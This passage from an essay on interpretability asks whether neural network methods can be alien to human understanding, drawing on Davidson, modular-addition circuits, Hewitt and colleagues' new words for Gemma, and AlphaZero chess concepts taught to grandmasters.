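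Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that whether a network counts as understood also depends on how precise the explanation has to be. There may therefore be no single point at which a method stops being alien. For example, the ρ-set account describes many S5 networks well enough to guarantee their accuracy, but not a low loss. Someone who cares only about right answers could reasonably say that we understand those networks, but someone who needs to know how much probability the networks assign to their answers could not.

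### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, a 1974 essay by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, suggests that nothing could be alien in the strongest sense. Davidson was arguing against the view that different cultures, or scientists of different eras, may organise the world through concepts so different that neither side can translate the other's.

Davidson assumed that having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language, so two schemes differ only if one language cannot be fully translated into the other. He then considered total and partial failures of translation separately.

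Davidson asked what reason we would have for thinking that a creature speaks a language if we couldn't translate anything it utters. We couldn't just answer that its sentences are mostly true, because to explain what makes a foreign sentence true, we have to restate it in our own words: "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson concluded that we have no idea of truth in a language that is independent of translation, so we can make no sense of a language whose sentences are mostly true but untranslatable.

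We might be able to translate most of what the creature says, but not all of it. To translate anything, we have to assume that the speaker agrees with us about most things, which is called the principle of charity. If a remaining sentence seems odd, we can blame a difference in concepts or beliefs, and Davidson thought that nothing could settle which it was. He concluded that the idea of a radically different conceptual scheme has no clear meaning. He added that this doesn't support the claim that everyone shares one scheme, since that claim relies on the same idea.

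The argument about total failure does not carry over well to neural networks. Small networks do not speak a language or assert anything, and we have evidence that they compute something whether or not we can translate their internal activity. Running a modular addition network on every pair of inputs shows that it adds correctly. ARC's 432-weight network is usually right, so it must have some method, although nobody can fully describe it. Davidson's reasoning cannot show that an adequate description of that method exists.

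Davidson's argument about partial failure has a closer counterpart in the study of networks. When a formula fits a network imperfectly, a researcher can suppose that the network carries out a familiar method badly or that it uses a different one. Chughtai and colleagues chose the first, more charitable reading when they attributed the variance they could not explain to imperfect multiplication. Unlike Davidson's interpreter, researchers can change a network's weights and see which explanation predicts the result, and this can at least narrow the choice.

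The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected to arguments of this kind in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He pointed out that some people could never learn to understand the general theory of relativity, but the theory does not depend on their understanding it. Other beings might likewise understand things that no human could. A defender of Davidson could reply that human language can still express the theory, regardless of who can follow it. But researchers who study neural networks most need descriptions that people can understand, because a correct description that no person could follow would not help anyone predict what a network will do.

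### Tasks with ready-made mathematics

Selection bias also weakens the optimistic inference. Researchers chose modular addition and permutations largely because mathematicians already understood them thoroughly, so it is not surprising that existing mathematics could describe the algorithms the networks learned.

Stander and colleagues found the work challenging and the circuits surprising, even though they had a small network, access to every possible input, and a task with a single right answer for each input. They also had a complete set of independent functions that could express anything the network might compute, and extensive existing theory about permutations. People who study larger models have none of these advantages. Stander and colleagues think that earlier projects of this kind succeeded in large part because the networks developed a distinct circuit that reflects the true structure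 of the task.

One reply is that good mathematics did not make the answers obvious, since two teams with the same mathematics available studied the same kind of network and described different algorithms. Researchers have also explained parts of networks whose tasks have no complete theory, such as the Sokoban network. But they could still use existing terms there, because computer scientists had long known about bidirectional search. Researchers did not have to develop a substantially new branch of mathematics in any of the successful cases, so these cases don't show what happens when a network's method requires one.

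Understanding a task also doesn't guarantee understanding the network that learns it. Finding the second-largest of ten numbers is simpler than multiplying permutations and easy to program, yet the network that learned to do it is still only partly explained. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the individual successes, but it does weaken the case for generalizing from them to other networks, because tasks whose mathematics is fully worked out are the least likely to produce a method that people have no words for.

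### Missing failures

Selection can also occur after the work is done, because researchers seldom publish failed attempts. Surveys of many networks partly correct for this when they report how many networks a description does not fit. These figures show how widely a description applies within one kind of network, but not how many other tasks researchers tried and gave up on.

An optimist can fairly reply that failures would be weak evidence against the claim that no method is permanently beyond description, since a team may have lacked time, skill or the right idea. But if failures never count against the claim, a list of successes that leaves them out cannot count for very much in its favour.

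Researchers could test the weak version more fairly by choosing a varied set of networks in advance, agreeing on what counts as an explanation, setting a time limit and publishing every result. AlgZoo comes closest to this so far, because ARC fixed the networks and the standard before inviting others to try. The results of such a test would still depend on the participants' skill, but they would show how often unfamiliar methods become familiar with a given amount of effort, which cannot be worked out from the published successes.

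### Names without mechanisms

A name can also make researchers seem to understand more than they do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's distinction between two kinds of faithfulness helps show where this has happened. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's internal activity at each layer.

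Several of the names were in use before researchers had shown that the networks' intermediate steps matched them. The unconfirmed steps include the matrix multiplication in group composition via representations and the addition of angles in GPT-J's "clock". Both names describe these steps as if researchers had observed them.

Still, mistakes can be easier to find when a name makes a definite claim. Because Chughtai and colleagues had specified matrix multiplication, Stander and colleagues knew what to look for and reported that they had not found it. Zhong and colleagues had said that the clock uses attention to multiply, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could then test in the published network. The name "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem" makes a much less specific claim, so it is harder to refute but less informative.

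A name is therefore poor evidence that a method is no longer alien. It makes the method sound familiar, and an apt image such as the pizza may make it easier to picture, but neither shows that anyone has an adequate description of it. To judge that, we have to look at the interventions and proofs behind the name.

### Description without intuition

A correct and complete description of a model may still not help people understand it. Millière and Buckner point out that one could in principle write out an entire language model as a single mathematical function, but they argue that this alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular situation. They use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that such restatements, for instance that a model merely multiplies matrices, can settle questions about how it works.

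Even for a small pizza network, a list of the weights did not explain how the network doubles an angle. Yip and colleagues found an integral that explains the doubling and also applies to other networks with different weights.

A useful description must therefore do more than restate the weights, but it does not have to be intuitive. The pizza formula predicts that a network will have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle, and a person can use that prediction without finding the method intuitive. Much of ordinary mathematics is like this. The five vectors of the standard ρ-set in four dimensions are harder to picture than a tetrahedron, but anyone who knows some algebra can check the angles between them.

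A method can remain unintuitive long after it has been adequately described. If "alien" means unintuitive, it is only partly true that analysis makes a computation familiar. Nanda came to see the clock algorithm as the obvious way for a network to add, but he had spent weeks working on it, and most people who use modular addition never will.

### New words for machine concepts

The researchers who analyzed these networks mostly used existing vocabulary. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that this will not be enough in general. They start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and propose neologisms, new words that would either teach a machine exactly what people mean or let people refer to something that only the machine distinguishes.

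In their view, a good new word is specific enough to be informative and general enough to be useful in many situations. A full description of a circuit is too detailed to work this way. They also think new words keep researchers from seeing human ideas where there are none. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new label would have reminded people that the network's version of sentiment probably differs from ours. The name "clock" carries a similar risk, because anyone who has read a clock face will assume they know how the network adds.

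Hewitt and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma, a language model from Google. They added one new word at a time to its vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt does not contain the word. They trained the embedding on pairs of responses to prompts that contained the word, to make the preferred response in each pair more likely.

Two of the words taught Gemma a human concept:

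- The first replaced "ensure" in instructions about length, such as a request for a response of 600 to 1,000 words. Without it, Gemma never met the length requirements in the test. With it, many more of its responses did.
- The other asked for variety. When Gemma had to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having found the number. Random guessing reaches 69% after ten guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied and its chances much better.

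The third word worked in the opposite direction, conveying a concept from the machine to people. Gemma scored its own responses, and Hewitt and colleagues trained the word on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses, so that it came to stand for responses that Gemma would score highly. Gemma wrote effusively and in rich language when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, but when asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused to give a recipe and warned about hazardous ingredients. Gemma gave the 50 "good" responses an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the 50 "not good" ones 3.2.

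The word evidently works with ordinary English, since its training had included no examples with "not". But only this third experiment involves a machine concept, and Hewitt and colleagues could explain in plain words that Gemma gives effusive answers high scores and refusals low ones. The difference in scores is also modest, and it is between two extremes, not between the new word and an ordinary request for a good answer. The experiment shows that a new word can be a convenient way to refer to a model's preferences, but not that existing words were inadequate.

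Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this. They agree that ordinary language may be able to describe any machine concept, but they expect some descriptions to be long and cumbersome. A short word is easier to use and to combine with others, as in "houseboat". Their title sounds more pessimistic than their argument. They make a good case that machine concepts can be unfamiliar and awkward to express, but that is far from showing that any are beyond human language.

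The pizza algorithm shows why a short name is convenient. Once Zhong and colleagues had named the method, they could speak of an "accompanying pizza", and other researchers could speak of "pizza neurons". Each phrase replaces a paragraph of trigonometry. The name made the method easier to think and argue about, though it added no idea that the trigonometry could not express.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

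AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can still be recovered from its internal activity. A learner may therefore arrive at many human ideas without any contact with them.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity and searched for suitable directions in four steps:

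1. They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred in a position with inferior sequences it had considered, and found a direction that separated the two.
2. They tested whether examples of the concept helped another AI agent to play similar positions better. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
3. They kept only concepts that AlphaZero's own games expressed better than human games did.
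4. They found chess positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives an example in which White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's exposed king. Most players would press on by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero withdraws the queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan reduces the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and say that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

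They therefore taught the concepts by example, without names or definitions. Four of the world's leading grandmasters, all former or current world champions, first tried to solve a set of puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The scores show how often they chose AlphaZero's moves:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
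| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles over the whole study. The percentages correspond to 12 puzzles in each test for three of them and 16 for the fourth, whose gain was one puzzle. The main text describes no control group, such as grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the final test.

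A higher score shows that a player agrees with AlphaZero, but not necessarily that the player understands it. A player might learn to expect surprising, slow moves without grasping the reason for them. The grandmasters' comments suggest that they followed and appreciated the plans, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

The selection problem takes a different form here, because Schut and colleagues deliberately kept concepts that another learner could pick up and discarded nearly all the rest. Their result shows that people can probably learn some of AlphaZero's new concepts, but not what share of them. The discarded 97.6% were not necessarily beyond human understanding, since many of those directions may have represented nothing useful.

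Hewitt and colleagues call the chess concepts "alien, but learnable". That is a contradiction in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, because they reserve "alien" for concepts that people cannot learn, but the disagreement is only about the word. The concepts were unfamiliar to the grandmasters, and plans like the queen's retreat went against their intuition. If the grandmasters' improvement was real, the concepts were not alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense.

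The grandmasters seem to have learned to use ideas that nobody had defined for them, whereas readers of the paper by Nanda and colleagues can write down the clock's formula for modular addition without being able to add that way in their heads. A person can thus learn a machine's concept through practice as well as from a written description, though practice alone does not let anyone prove what the machine will do.

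In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) use "alien" in yet another way. They examined a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In deeper layers, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%, which they describe as a drift "toward alien representations".

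This test could detect only concepts that people had already labelled. It shows that the deeper layers represent those concepts less clearly, but not what they represent instead or whether a person could learn it. Schut and colleagues took their teachable concepts from the late layers of AlphaZero, where the program's own games varied in more independent ways than human games did. AlphaZero is a different network, so this result does not establish what the transformer's deeper layers contain, but it suggests that strong players can learn concepts missing from human chess.
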